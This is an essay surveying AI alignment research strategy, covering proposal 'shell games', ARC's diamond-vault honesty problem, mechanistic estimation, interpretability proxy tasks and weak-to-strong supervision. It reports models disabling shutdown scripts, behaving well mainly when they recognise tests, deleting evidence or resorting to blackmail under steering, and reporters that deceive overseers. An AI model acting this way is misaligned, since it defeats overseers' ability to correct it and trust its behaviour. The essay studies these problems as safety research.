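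The first result is evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond the situations a developer trains on, which counts against the idea that training teaches only shallow habits. But Soares's prediction is about a system that has moved far beyond its training and can see why it might resist correction, and neither experiment created that situation.

### Shell games

The remaining assumption is that the parts are independent. In *Shell games*, TsviBT (2022) argues that each part of an alignment proposal can look sound because the difficulty is always in some other part. The title refers to the street trick in which the ball is never under the shell you choose.

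The writer TsviBT compares this to arguing with the inventor of a perpetual motion wheel, whose answers each sound reasonable until someone asks about the next piece. The inventor says the wheel keeps turning because its weights sit further from the centre on the way down than on the way up. Asked what moves the weights outward, the inventor says they slide sideways, which takes almost no work. Asked how they get back in, the inventor says a ramp pushes them at the bottom. But the ramp also pushes against the wheel and slows it down.

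An alignment proposal can go wrong when it combines many weak AIs into a powerful system. If the whole system can transform the world, then something in it, perhaps the interaction of several components, has to work out how. People need to understand that process to know what the system is aiming for. The proposal's designer may say that every component is safe because it is too weak to do much harm, but people can't infer the system's aim from that.

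TsviBT's other example is about where an AI's new knowledge comes from. Suppose a designer says training will teach the AI to use its knowledge as people want. If the AI makes its most important discoveries after training, its aims have to stay the same while its understanding changes. If it makes them during training, the training process has to find knowledge that people don't have, and the designer has to explain why a process capable of that is safe. A proposal can seem to avoid both problems if the designer moves the discoveries to whichever stage the listener isn't asking about.

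This is why TsviBT, in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (November 2025), tells beginners to work mainly on complete proposals for useful, safe AI. They should try to break about five of them, then come up with one or two of their own and break those too. TsviBT says that someone who studies only components won't learn about shell games. This is nearly the opposite of Arbital's advice to pick one subproblem and make a precise claim about it. A newcomer could combine the two by breaking several complete proposals and then choosing a subproblem on which all of them failed.

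The shutdown problem shows why researchers need to check a whole proposal, even in a tiny model. Anyone who checked only whether utility indifference stopped the agent from interfering with its shutdown button would have missed that the agent could still build machinery that ignored the button.

Yudkowsky pressed a similar point in a public discussion with Geoffrey Irving, a researcher known for work on debate. In a debate, AIs argue and people judge who is right, in the hope that judges can assess arguments they couldn't have produced. Yudkowsky asked where the reliability comes from if judges tend to make the same mistakes. He also asked what judges need besides freedom from shared bias, since debate clearly wouldn't work if they tossed coins. Irving said it was a good question and that he might need to get back to him. One reader of the essay objected that the difficulty isn't specific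 to debate, because human alignment researchers also disagree and somebody has to decide which of them is right.

Demanding one decisive step can be unfair. TsviBT notes that a building can be sound even though different beams carry the load depending on where people put the furniture. Yudkowsky gives the example of a sceptic who insists on knowing which monkey gave birth to a non-monkey, when the change happened through a long series of small steps. Alignment has no equivalent of the physical law that guarantees some step in a perpetual motion machine must be wrong.

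Yudkowsky's title refers to Aesop's fable about mice who agree to hang a bell on the cat and then realise that none of them can do it. A commenter pointed out that "any mouse near the cat gets eaten" only describes what has happened so far. The mice could build a trap that attaches the bell, or persuade the cat's owners to do it.

### Which part is the hardest?

Researchers have to know which part is hardest before they can start with it, and they don't agree. Soares thinks it is harder to aim an AI at anything at all than to decide where to aim it. *Focus on the Hardest Part First* gives a similar answer, that nobody knows how to make a system robustly "want" something. Wentworth's answer is getting a better general understanding of agency and of what happens inside neural networks. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger worries about overseeing systems smarter than their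 overseers and about models that behave well for the wrong reasons. These answers overlap, but a new researcher would do quite different work depending on which one they followed.

The hardest part may also exist only because of how researchers divided the problem. Many separate outer alignment, finding a training objective that rewards the right things, from inner alignment, getting the AI to actually pursue that objective. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that an AI doesn't have to care precisely and exclusively about its training objective to be aligned, and that making it do so might be harder than solving alignment as a whole. If that is right, a researcher who starts with inner alignment because it is the hardest part is working on a problem that a different plan would avoid.

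Even when people choose correctly, working directly on the hardest part can produce nothing for years. TsviBT worked on the hard problem for about a decade and now considers it so difficult that enhancing human intelligence would be a better investment. In reply to a comment, TsviBT compared alignment to reaching the moon with the technology of ancient Greece. In the analogy, much current research is like drawing better sketches of the moon, while agent foundations is like pure mathematics, which eventually leads to calculus and becomes useful for rockets long after that. TsviBT suspects some faster approach exists but doesn't know what it is.

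A comment on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* gives the usual reply to this, the mathematician Richard Hamming's idea that a problem is important when you have a reasonable attack on it, regardless of how much depends on the answer. The commenter also makes a version of Pólya's case for easier problems, saying that clearing away the easy parts helps people concentrate on what remains.

Soares's own forecast makes a direct attack hard to defend with the ordering rule alone. He guessed in 2022 that, at the pace of the previous decade, research like MIRI's would take a century to understand minds well enough to align them. When a part takes that long, its chance of failure per year is small, so the rule favours shorter tasks unless failures show up early. But a field doesn't need a single order, because different people can work on A and C at the same time. Soares complained that so few people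 had chosen C. He counted three to six doing work like MIRI's, and thought that with fifty, one of them might find a thread that unravels the rest.

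## Can a problem be made smaller and keep what makes it hard?

Some researchers try to avoid choosing between an easy problem and the hardest one. They look for a problem that fits on a whiteboard but that they can't solve with any method they know. If they choose well, a method that solves the small problem should also help with the large one.

### Looking for one bad story

Paul Christiano described a way of doing this in 2021. He starts with an ordinary method of training an AI and proposes a change that should stop the AI from deceiving people and resisting correction. Then he tries to tell a story in which the changed method still produces such an AI, or costs so much more that developers wouldn't use it. If he finds one, he adds detail, such as how the AI gets control of a camera and what its developers were training it to do. If the detail exposes a contradiction, he drops the story.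 Otherwise, he treats the method as a failure and looks for another.

Christiano gives up on a method if he can think of one failure that is consistent with everything he knows about the world, even if he doubts it will ever happen. He thinks this strict standard speeds up research, because inventing one failure is quicker than finding out how a method behaves in practice. He also doesn't have to predict what future AI will look like.

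One of his stories was about an AI that predicts the world by simulating it atom by atom. He realised this was impossible, because the computer running the simulation would be part of the world it had to simulate. But the AI could still use a coarser model that was just as unfamiliar to people, so a more realistic version of the story had the same problem.

Computer scientists do something similar when they look for the input that makes an algorithm run slowest. Unlike that input, a story about the world can't be written out in full, so alignment researchers have to judge whether it is plausible. Christiano guessed he had a 25 to 50% chance of finding a method that survived. If none did, he hoped the failures would have enough in common to explain why.

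### Two reporters that fit the same data

The diamond vault example comes from this way of working. Christiano and colleagues call the honest reporter the direct translator, and the reporter that predicts what a viewer would conclude the human simulator.

To make the difference exact, they suppose the AI and the owner each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which. The owner's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The AI's net might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the diamond among the AI's variables and converts its position into one of the owner's values. The human simulator takes only the plan and the footage, feeds them into a copy of the owner's net, and reports what the owner would believe.

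The two score equally well in training while people judge the footage correctly. When people make mistakes, the human simulator scores higher because it copies those mistakes. Friedl and colleagues have proved a version of this. In their model, if the evaluator's mistakes during training are regular enough to learn, every agent that does as well as possible on the training objective is dishonest.

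The vault report continues as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker, who looks for a case where that training still produces the human simulator.

The builder suggests having a person operate the vault and try to fool the people watching. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but a viewer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. Since the operator knows the truth, training can penalise a reporter that imitates the viewer. But the breaker points out that training might produce a reporter that imitates a more careful viewer, who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would pass every test the operator could set but miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that no person knows.

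The cost objection from the first section applies to giving the operator AI assistants. The builder could also let people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the footage. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", and then they couldn't answer the question either.

Next, the builder tries to penalise the human simulator for its complexity. The simulator has to contain a model of a whole person, while the translator only has to look up a few variables, so favouring simpler reporters in training might select the translator. This fails if the AI's model of the world is large enough, because finding the diamond in it could take more instructions than imitating a person.

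A more subtle penalty uses the order of events. If the AI works out the future step by step, it predicts the theft before the final footage, so the builder could favour reporters that need only the early steps. The breaker imagines a robber who first rigs the camera to show a diamond forever, and takes the diamond later. From then on, even before the theft, the owner is certain to believe the diamond is safe. A reporter that has learned to answer as early as possible might stop there and say the diamond is safe.

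Christiano and colleagues found no method that worked in every story. They thought limiting the reporter's computing time was the most promising approach, since the translator can reuse work the AI has already done.

### What the vault leaves out

The vault problem covers only a small part of alignment. Christiano and colleagues set aside the complexity and inconsistency of human values, the incentives of powerful optimisers, the meaning of corrigibility, and the question of how an agent should make decisions. They keep the limit on computation and the gap between what an AI knows and what people can check, and they let the AI be as capable as the breaker likes.

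They think this might be enough to make AI safe to use. If people can get truthful answers to plain questions about whether they are alive and well, they can put off harder questions about what they want until they are wiser. The answers have to rule out trickery, but they don't have to explain it. For example, if somebody swaps your chair for an identical one while you are out of the room, the AI must not say that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it, but it doesn't have to describe how the swap was done.

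In the report, Christiano and colleagues also warned against simplifying too much. A trained network might contain a process that learns or pursues goals of its own, which is a different difficulty from matching the AI's concepts to human ones. They were sceptical of research that assumes either difficulty is solved in order to study the other, because both lines of research could miss important problems. Yet they mostly studied how to match concepts, and couldn't say whether this made up 50% or 5% of what remained.

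Friedl and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so there are no concepts to match. Training can still produce the human simulator. The assumption makes their negative result more informative, because it means that sharing concepts wouldn't be enough to guarantee honesty. If they had found a method that worked, the same assumption would have been a weakness, since the method might fail if the concepts differed.

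### When no single decision matters much

In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano makes the problem smaller in another way, by considering only situations where no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about how the AI behaves on average over a long time. In this setting, the AI can't seize control or corrupt its own training before developers notice and retrain it. This removes the danger of an AI that behaves well until one catastrophic moment, but developers still have to find a good objective to train it on.

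Suppose one decision can do at most ρ units of harm, the AI makes *T* decisions in total, and developers need *k* decisions' worth of time to retrain it on what has happened. Christiano's aim is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned AI, to roughly

ρ × k × √T

If ρ and *k* are both 1, the limit on total loss is about 100 units over 10,000 decisions, or 0.01 per decision. Over a million decisions it is about 1,000 units, or 0.001 per decision, because the AI keeps learning from its mistakes. But if retraining takes 100 decisions, the limit for the first 10,000 rises to 10,000 units, which is as bad as getting every decision completely wrong. The limit would provide no guarantee if a single decision could destroy everything of value.

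Christiano argues that ordinary training would meet this target if developers had a perfect objective. The mathematics is established for simple kinds of model, and he expects something similar for neural networks. He considers this a good subproblem because it is never harder than the original, it is easier in clear ways, and solving it would be real progress.

The low-stakes version can still end badly. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. In that world, an AI could make things worse through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand.

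One reader, looking back at the piece, thought later techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on this version of the problem. That is plausible for work people can check, but retraining only helps if somebody can tell which decisions were bad. If the footage always looks perfect, the owner will keep rewarding the plan that swapped the diamond for a fake, however small each theft is.

### Does the vault contain the hard part?

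Soares thinks the plan to elicit an AI's knowledge assumes away the hard part. Christiano replied that the objection was too vague to engage with. He wanted to know what the AI would be computing after a sharp left turn, and why a reporter that had been accurate until then would stop being accurate. He thought the worry that the AI's concepts might become too advanced for the reporter amounted to saying that the vault problem might not have a solution.

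Christiano said his group already looked for failures like this. They listed ways an AI's abilities could extend far beyond its training, such as by following longer chains of logic or continuing to learn by trial and error after release. Then they asked whether a proposed safeguard would extend as far. He had found real problems this way, but none that seemed to rule out the approach.

John Wentworth objected that stating the problem precisely might itself be the hard part. If so, people who work only on difficulties they can already describe precisely are bound to fail. He thought researchers should notice when similar obstacles keep appearing in different plans, and try to work out what those obstacles have in common before anyone can define it. He compared ignoring such hints to having no opinion on whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is finished.

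Christiano answered that by "concrete" he meant only that people should be able to give examples, not that they had to be formal. He was happy to generalise from a pattern of failures, but he didn't think the idea of a sharp left turn came from one. In his view, existing plans all failed for simpler reasons, so nobody could point to a plan that had overcome those and then failed because of a sharp left turn. In a comparison he admitted was unfair, a cryptographer is trying to stop a known attack, and a sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

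Christiano is reasonable to ask for examples, since a researcher can't do much with a difficulty that has none. But the lack of examples is weak evidence that the difficulty doesn't exist. If every plan fails early, nobody would have seen a later failure even if the plans had one.

Christiano also guessed that Soares and Yudkowsky thought he was precise about the parts that don't matter and had pushed all the difficulty into the parts he left vague. This is TsviBT's shell game again, and we can check for it by looking at what happened to the vague parts.

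### Explaining a network well enough to predict it

In 2021 Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress, either toward a solution or toward a clear understanding of why the problem was hard. The Alignment Research Center also had to work out what an explanation is before it could build its alarm. *Competing with sampling* (2025), by a researcher at the center, describes a shift to the more concrete goal of predicting a network's behaviour better than random sampling can.

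Sampling means running the network on many random inputs and assuming it would behave similarly on the rest. This works well for common behaviour, but if a network does something catastrophic on one in a billion inputs, a million samples will probably miss it. The Center wants to estimate how often such behaviour occurs from the network's internal numbers, without having to observe it first. It calls this a mechanistic estimate.

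The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with prime factors. Suppose someone wants to know whether more of the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even or an odd number of prime factors. They check 1,000 numbers and find that 530 have an even number of factors and 470 have an odd number. A sampler would conclude that even counts lead by 6% across the whole range. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect a tie and treats each check as evidence about that number only, so it would estimate a lead of 60 out of a billion.

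The second approach is safer when the system being studied might mislead people. Training pushes a network to look good to its developers, so its behaviour on the inputs they check may be a poor predictor of its behaviour on other inputs.

The Center conjectures that, for any type of network, some mechanistic method is on average at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The Center hopes eventually to use such a method to estimate the chance that a model causes a catastrophe, and then to train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

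### A network with ten parameters

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center released *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Large language models have billions. The largest *AlgZoo* network that the researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32.

The simplest model explained has 10 parameters. It reads two numbers, one after the other, and has to pick the second largest, which here is just the smaller one. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries.

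The researchers also built a perfect version by hand, which is easier to follow. It has two neurons, each holding a number that can't go below zero. Suppose the inputs are 3 and then 5. After the first input, the neurons hold 3 and 0. After the second, the first neuron calculates 5 − 3 = 2, and the second calculates 3 − 5 = −2, which becomes 0. The first neuron's value is larger, so the network selects the first input, 3. If the inputs were reversed, the second neuron's value would be larger and the network would select the second input.

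The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its parameters are slightly off. A graph of all possible pairs of inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge the network compares some multiple of the first input with some multiple of the second. In four wedges the multiples differ, but only in ways that favour the right answer. The other two wedges contain all the pairs of nearly equal inputs. There the multiples agree to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network gets only some of these pairs wrong. The geometry gives an error rate of 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000, which is very close to what the researchers measured.

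They use a method called surprise accounting to judge whether this is a full understanding. Each yes-or-no check in an explanation counts as one bit of surprise if it could have gone either way. They checked the signs of all ten parameters and the sizes of four (14 bits), and which multiple was larger in four of the wedges (4 bits). The close match in the remaining two wedges counts for 11 bits each. The total is 40 bits, with almost nothing left unexplained. An understanding is full if its total is no larger than the amount of selection, also in bits, that training used to find the network. The researchers think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard.

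But they got that result by checking every wedge, and the number of wedges grows exponentially with the network's depth. For a much deeper network, the list of checks would contain far more information than the parameters, so it wouldn't count as an explanation. Someone who practised only on the smallest network could easily develop a method that is useless for any other.

The 32-parameter network does the same task with three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers had to use approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The next network they studied closely has 432 parameters, handles ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found one neuron that tracks the largest number before the latest one, and another that records how far the latest number exceeds it. They could describe 5 of the 16 neurons in roughly this way, but most of the other 11 have too many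 strong connections. They used the same idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they still couldn't explain the trained network's accuracy.

The Center has made this an open challenge. A solution has to match random sampling at estimating the 432-parameter network's accuracy, using the same amount of computation. Language models can easily do the network's task, so a researcher who can't explain this network is a long way from fully explaining a language model.

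### Random networks and trained ones

In its best result so far, the Alignment Research Center describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of an untrained network with random parameters more efficiently than sampling. The algorithm calculates each layer's statistics from those of the previous layer. The Center has also started a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd to improve on its methods for these networks.

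A random network is a much easier case in one respect, because training hasn't given it any structure. For trained networks, the Center plans to record structure as it forms during training. It doesn't want to rely on inspecting the finished network, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing more than running it would.

This part of the plan is at an early stage. The 2026 overview says that the Center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure in this way, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". Work on the alarm is mostly on hold, and according to the overview, it's unclear how the alarm would work. The Center still has no clear definition of "mechanistic".

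These gaps give some support to Wentworth. The vault made one failure precise enough for anyone to argue about, but researchers following it up have spent much of their effort working out how to state the next problem. They have also found ways to measure progress, which earlier discussions of "explanation" lacked.

### Checking whether a simplification has lost the point

Before spending a year on a small problem, a researcher can try the methods known to fail on the full one. If one of them works, the researcher should find out why. Checking every case works on the 10-parameter network because there are only six wedges, but it is infeasible on the 432-parameter network, so the larger network is the better place to look for a method that scales. Random sampling works well on random networks partly because nobody has trained them to look good. A method that beats sampling on these networks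 is progress on estimation, but it hasn't yet been tested on a network that behaves well only when people are checking.

When a new method succeeds on the small problem, the researcher can add the missing difficulties back one at a time and look for a scenario in which the method fails. If a reporter works when the AI and the owner share all their concepts, the next step would be to try it with an AI that has no concept of a diamond. If nobody can say which difficulty to add next, or what would then count as failure, the small problem has become separate from the original one.

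This procedure only catches difficulties that somebody can describe. If Wentworth is right that nobody has managed to state the hard part, a small problem could pass every check and still leave it out.

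## Do results on today's systems carry over to the systems that matter?

Most empirical alignment research uses a stand-in for future systems, either a current model or one trained to misbehave. A method that works on the stand-in may depend on a property that future systems won't have.

### A distant goal and a task for today

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team describes one way to manage this risk in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team had aimed to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but dropped this as its main goal after disappointing progress.

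It now recommends tying each project to what it calls a North Star, a goal that would clearly help if reached. One example is stopping future models from behaving differently when people test them. Nobody can measure progress on that directly, so the team picks a proxy task on a current model. Researchers could take a model that behaves better when it recognises a test, and try to suppress that recognition.

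The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them think they were closer to the goal. A lie detector that only catches a model writing "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss a model that lies strategically. The team therefore advises researchers to keep looking for ways they could succeed at the task without getting closer to the goal. The team also thinks some goals have no good proxy yet. For example, future models may reason in strings of numbers instead of words, and the team would rather wait to see such models than guess how to detect deception in them.

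The last part of the method is to try the simplest techniques first, as the team did when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being shut down. The model was working through a list of maths problems and learned that it would be shut down before it finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added an instruction that allowing shutdown came first, it always complied, so they did not need to look inside the network.

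Even this modest result didn't fully carry over. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown despite the same clarification.

### The tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised

The DeepMind team's main example is Anthropic's 2025 testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%.

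Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports results from 100 "honeypot" scenarios, which offer a model a tempting opportunity to do something wrong. In one, the model works for a company and learns that a compliance scan is about to uncover its own misconduct. It has a chance to delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a log. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the scenarios, and in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

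The researchers used activation steering to suppress the network's recognition that it was being tested. They recorded its internal activity as it read a sentence about an AI being tested, and again as it read one about an AI talking with a user. The difference between the two recordings is a direction called a steering vector. Pushing the network's activity in the opposite direction while it runs should make it process a scenario less like a test.

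They chose fourteen vectors, some found by other methods. Every vector they tested made the model mention tests less often. The most effective raised misbehaviour to 8 or 9%, but most led to rates of 1 to 5% or no misbehaviour. Ten random vectors produced none, which suggests the effect didn't come simply from disturbing the network.

The DeepMind team considers today's alignment tests highly contrived, and wonders whether the model in this example was recognising fiction in general more than tests. It also points out that the vector might contain concepts related to misalignment, in which case steering could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers have to check for it.

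Anthropic couldn't rule this out either, although the sentences used to make the vectors don't mention good or bad behaviour. In the compliance scenario, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual for a model that misbehaves without steering. The steering may have damaged its reasoning, or made it take every available action without thinking about ethics.

The results also depended on the test. In all 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, the unsteered model wrote that it was being tested, and it never misbehaved. Steering produced misbehaviour in only one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, the model mentioned a test 10% of the time, and it never misbehaved, even under steering.

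The DeepMind post claims more than this evidence supports when it says the tests "weren't measuring alignment". The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypot scenarios and over 40% of the sabotage ones, more than the steered Sonnet 4.5 in both cases. Anthropic concluded that the newer model really had improved, and that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests. The post also says the model deliberately chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic notes that a simpler explanation would be enough, since noticing a test might just remind a model of its principles.

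### Did the steering result hold up?

One way to check steering is to use it on a model when researchers already know how it behaves outside tests. Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels, to its Python code more often when it was being evaluated. They then steered it with a vector taken from the model before this training. During evaluations, the steered model wrote code as it would in ordinary use. This is good evidence that steering can recover hidden behaviour, at least when the behaviour is a harmless habit that researchers trained into the model.

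*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes another model, which had learned to produce a marker when it recognised an evaluation. Telling this model that the scenario wasn't an evaluation made the marker almost disappear, and worked better than steering vectors. The DeepMind team had thought of no method it expected to beat steering on Sonnet 4.5. Plain instructions may work less well on a model that has reason to doubt them, so the best method on one stand-in may not be the best on another.

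Steering has also had different effects on different Claude models. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that it made Claude Opus 4.5 mention tests less often but had little effect on its misbehaviour. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts that resembled honeypots, and Hua guesses that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of being tested as a reminder to behave. In a later model, one steering vector moderately increased misbehaviour and random vectors had much smaller effects, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

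The choice of random vectors may matter a lot. An AI-written news report, Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, describes an attempt by the UK AI Security Institute to repeat Anthropic's method on the open model GLM-5. One vector, made from a pair of sentences about putting a book on the top or bottom shelf, changed how often the model resorted to blackmail about as much as a vector meant to suppress awareness of tests. If the report is right, a change in behaviour after steering isn't enough to show that the model had been behaving well because it recognised a test.

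A fall in how often a model mentions tests doesn't show that it recognizes them less often, either. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) could tell test prompts from ordinary conversations better than chance using the internal numbers of each of six open models. But this internal signal barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to write that it was being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 for every model.

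How a model responds also depends on which type of test it takes the prompt to be. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the prompt as a test of its ability than as a test of its limits. So two interventions could reduce mentions of testing equally but affect safety quite differently.

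Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal activity seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had modest effects on its behaviour.

### Sparse autoencoders and the wrong measure

A proxy task can also show that a promising tool is less useful than people hoped. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which split a network's activity into features that people can read. A layer's activity is a long list of numbers, and each number usually helps represent many different things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. For example, Anthropic labelled one feature it found in Sonnet 4.5 "Fake or suspicious content".

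The rewritten activity never exactly matches the original, so researchers measured how much of the network's performance remained when they substituted one for the other, using a given number of features. New designs improved the trade-off between performance and the number of features, and the tools also worked on the largest models.

But the team had no way to interpret the improvement. A perfect reconstruction would have been extremely valuable but seemed unrealistic. Nobody could say how small the error had to be before the features became useful, or what they would be useful for. The team thinks it learned little about this in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many people to the technique.

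The researchers learned more when they tried to use the features for specific tasks. Classifiers built on readable features mostly did not cope better with unfamiliar data, although the researchers had predicted they would because they would be less likely to rely on accidental patterns. Results were also poor on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge from a model. One study found that the features made better classifiers for personal information, except on English-only data, where they did worse.

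The team eventually gave this research a lower priority. It thinks researchers who already know what they want to study do better to build a dataset for it, but it still considers sparse autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody thought to look for. For example, researchers studying why models make up facts found features that seemed to track whether a model had learned anything about the person or thing in question. By changing these features, they could make the model invent an answer where it would normally say it didn't know, or say it didn't know the answer to a simple question.

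Sonnet 4.5 fits this division of labour fairly well, because sparse autoencoders were useful in the investigation even though a simpler method beat them on one proxy task. According to the DeepMind team, the best way to suppress test recognition was a vector from a single pair of sentences, despite all the work that had gone into sparse autoencoders. But a sparse autoencoder had helped Anthropic notice which features grew stronger during training. When Anthropic steered the model in longer simulated conversations, suppressing the "Fake or suspicious content" feature was among the interventions that increased several kinds of bad behaviour.

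### The case for understanding the whole network

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied to the pragmatists a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao still wants to understand neural networks fully, mainly because future systems will probably be very different from current ones, so results may not carry over. If researchers know why a method works, they can tell which changes would break it. Otherwise they are like someone who fixes a program by switching settings on and off until it runs, without knowing when it will fail again.

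As evidence of progress, Gao compares circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In 2022, researchers traced how a small language model identifies which person in a sentence receives something. Their circuit contained over two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the explanation involved more than 1,500, and it left out another major type of component. Gao's team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

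The new circuits also passed a slightly stricter test. The researchers replaced the activity of everything outside a circuit with its average over general training text, and the behaviour persisted. The earlier work used averages over examples of the task itself, which can preserve some information about the task.

Gao acknowledges an important weakness in the comparison. The 2022 researchers explained an existing model, while Gao's team trained new ones from scratch to be easy to interpret. Gao guesses that the techniques could be extended to existing models. Until somebody does this, ambitious interpretability also relies on stand-ins whose results may not carry over to the systems that matter, as does work on the tiny *AlgZoo* networks.

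Gao agrees with the DeepMind team that research needs feedback, but would get it by testing explanations directly. One such test is to predict a network's internal activity from an explanation, substitute the prediction for the real activity, and measure how much the network's performance drops. Every existing technique scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, which Gao sees as room for measurable progress. The DeepMind team, by contrast, would judge even ambitious work by what it helps people do.

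Some critics think that proxy tasks will lead researchers to neglect understanding. A project that looks inside a network has to compete with easier methods, such as changing the prompt. If researchers continue only the projects that improve a score, they may abandon one that was teaching them how the network represents something. Richard Ngo made a similar objection in an exchange with Rohin Shah, saying that researchers rarely have a plan for how the most important discoveries will help.

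The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding. Even correctly predicting what will happen when you change part of a network can count as such a task. In another, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked colleagues to identify it. The team admits that this exercise was imperfect, because some of the successful methods amounted to searching the training data for suspicious documents.

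The DeepMind post's main example also fits its method poorly. The Sonnet 4.5 work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model toward thinking it was in real use. Lindsey finds objective tasks helpful for checking a result at the end, but not particularly helpful before that. According to the post, choosing vectors by how much misbehaviour they produced would have been harmful, because it would have rewarded vectors that cause misbehaviour. This proxy task therefore worked partly because nobody optimised for it.

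Full understanding of a large network may not be possible. A commenter on Gao's post argued that such a network contains far more detail than a person could hold in mind, and that being sure of any answer about it would also require ruling out hidden structure elsewhere that makes the answer wrong. Another commenter defended the goal of full understanding, arguing that cruder tools eventually stop working. Developers who train a model to look good to a detector may teach it to evade the detector, and checks based on a deeper explanation might be harder to evade.

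I am more convinced by Gao's argument for why understanding would help than by the evidence that complete understanding is achievable. But researchers can use even a partial explanation to identify where a method is likely to fail.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Weak-to-strong generalisation is one of the most direct stand-ins for the full problem. To study how people could supervise AI much smarter than themselves, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used a small model in place of the people and a large model in place of the smarter AI.

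They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some mistakes. Then they trained the large model on those flawed labels. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. They scored the result by the share of the performance gap that the large model recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

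Suppose the small supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the large model would reach 90% if trained on correct labels. If the large model reaches 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of the gap, a score of (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5. A score of 0 would mean it did no better than its supervisor.

The large model consistently did better than its supervisor, though it could have learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. On standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. With an extra training term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%. The researchers think the weak labels only had to bring out what the large model already knew, not teach it the task.

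The results were much worse when models had to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, as RLHF requires. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. None of their methods worked consistently in every setting.

They also listed two ways the experiment may be easier than the real case. One is that a large model may have no good internal representation of how a small model makes mistakes, which makes those mistakes hard to copy. A superhuman model, however, will have read a great deal about people and should be very good at predicting human mistakes. That ability is what makes the human simulator dangerous in the diamond vault problem. The experiment could therefore leave out the hard part of the vault problem while looking very similar to it.

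The other difference is that the large model's training text already contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, so researchers only had to draw out human-level ability. If a future model discovers something no person knows, its training text won't contain any examples of people getting it right, and the knowledge may be harder to draw out.

### What happened when others built on it

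Theoretical work since then has partly explained when the method succeeds. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error in a simplified setting. These limits depend heavily on how good the supervisor is, and according to the analysis, a student trained for too long will start to fit the supervisor's mistakes. This isn't entirely encouraging, because people will lack better supervision in the full problem.

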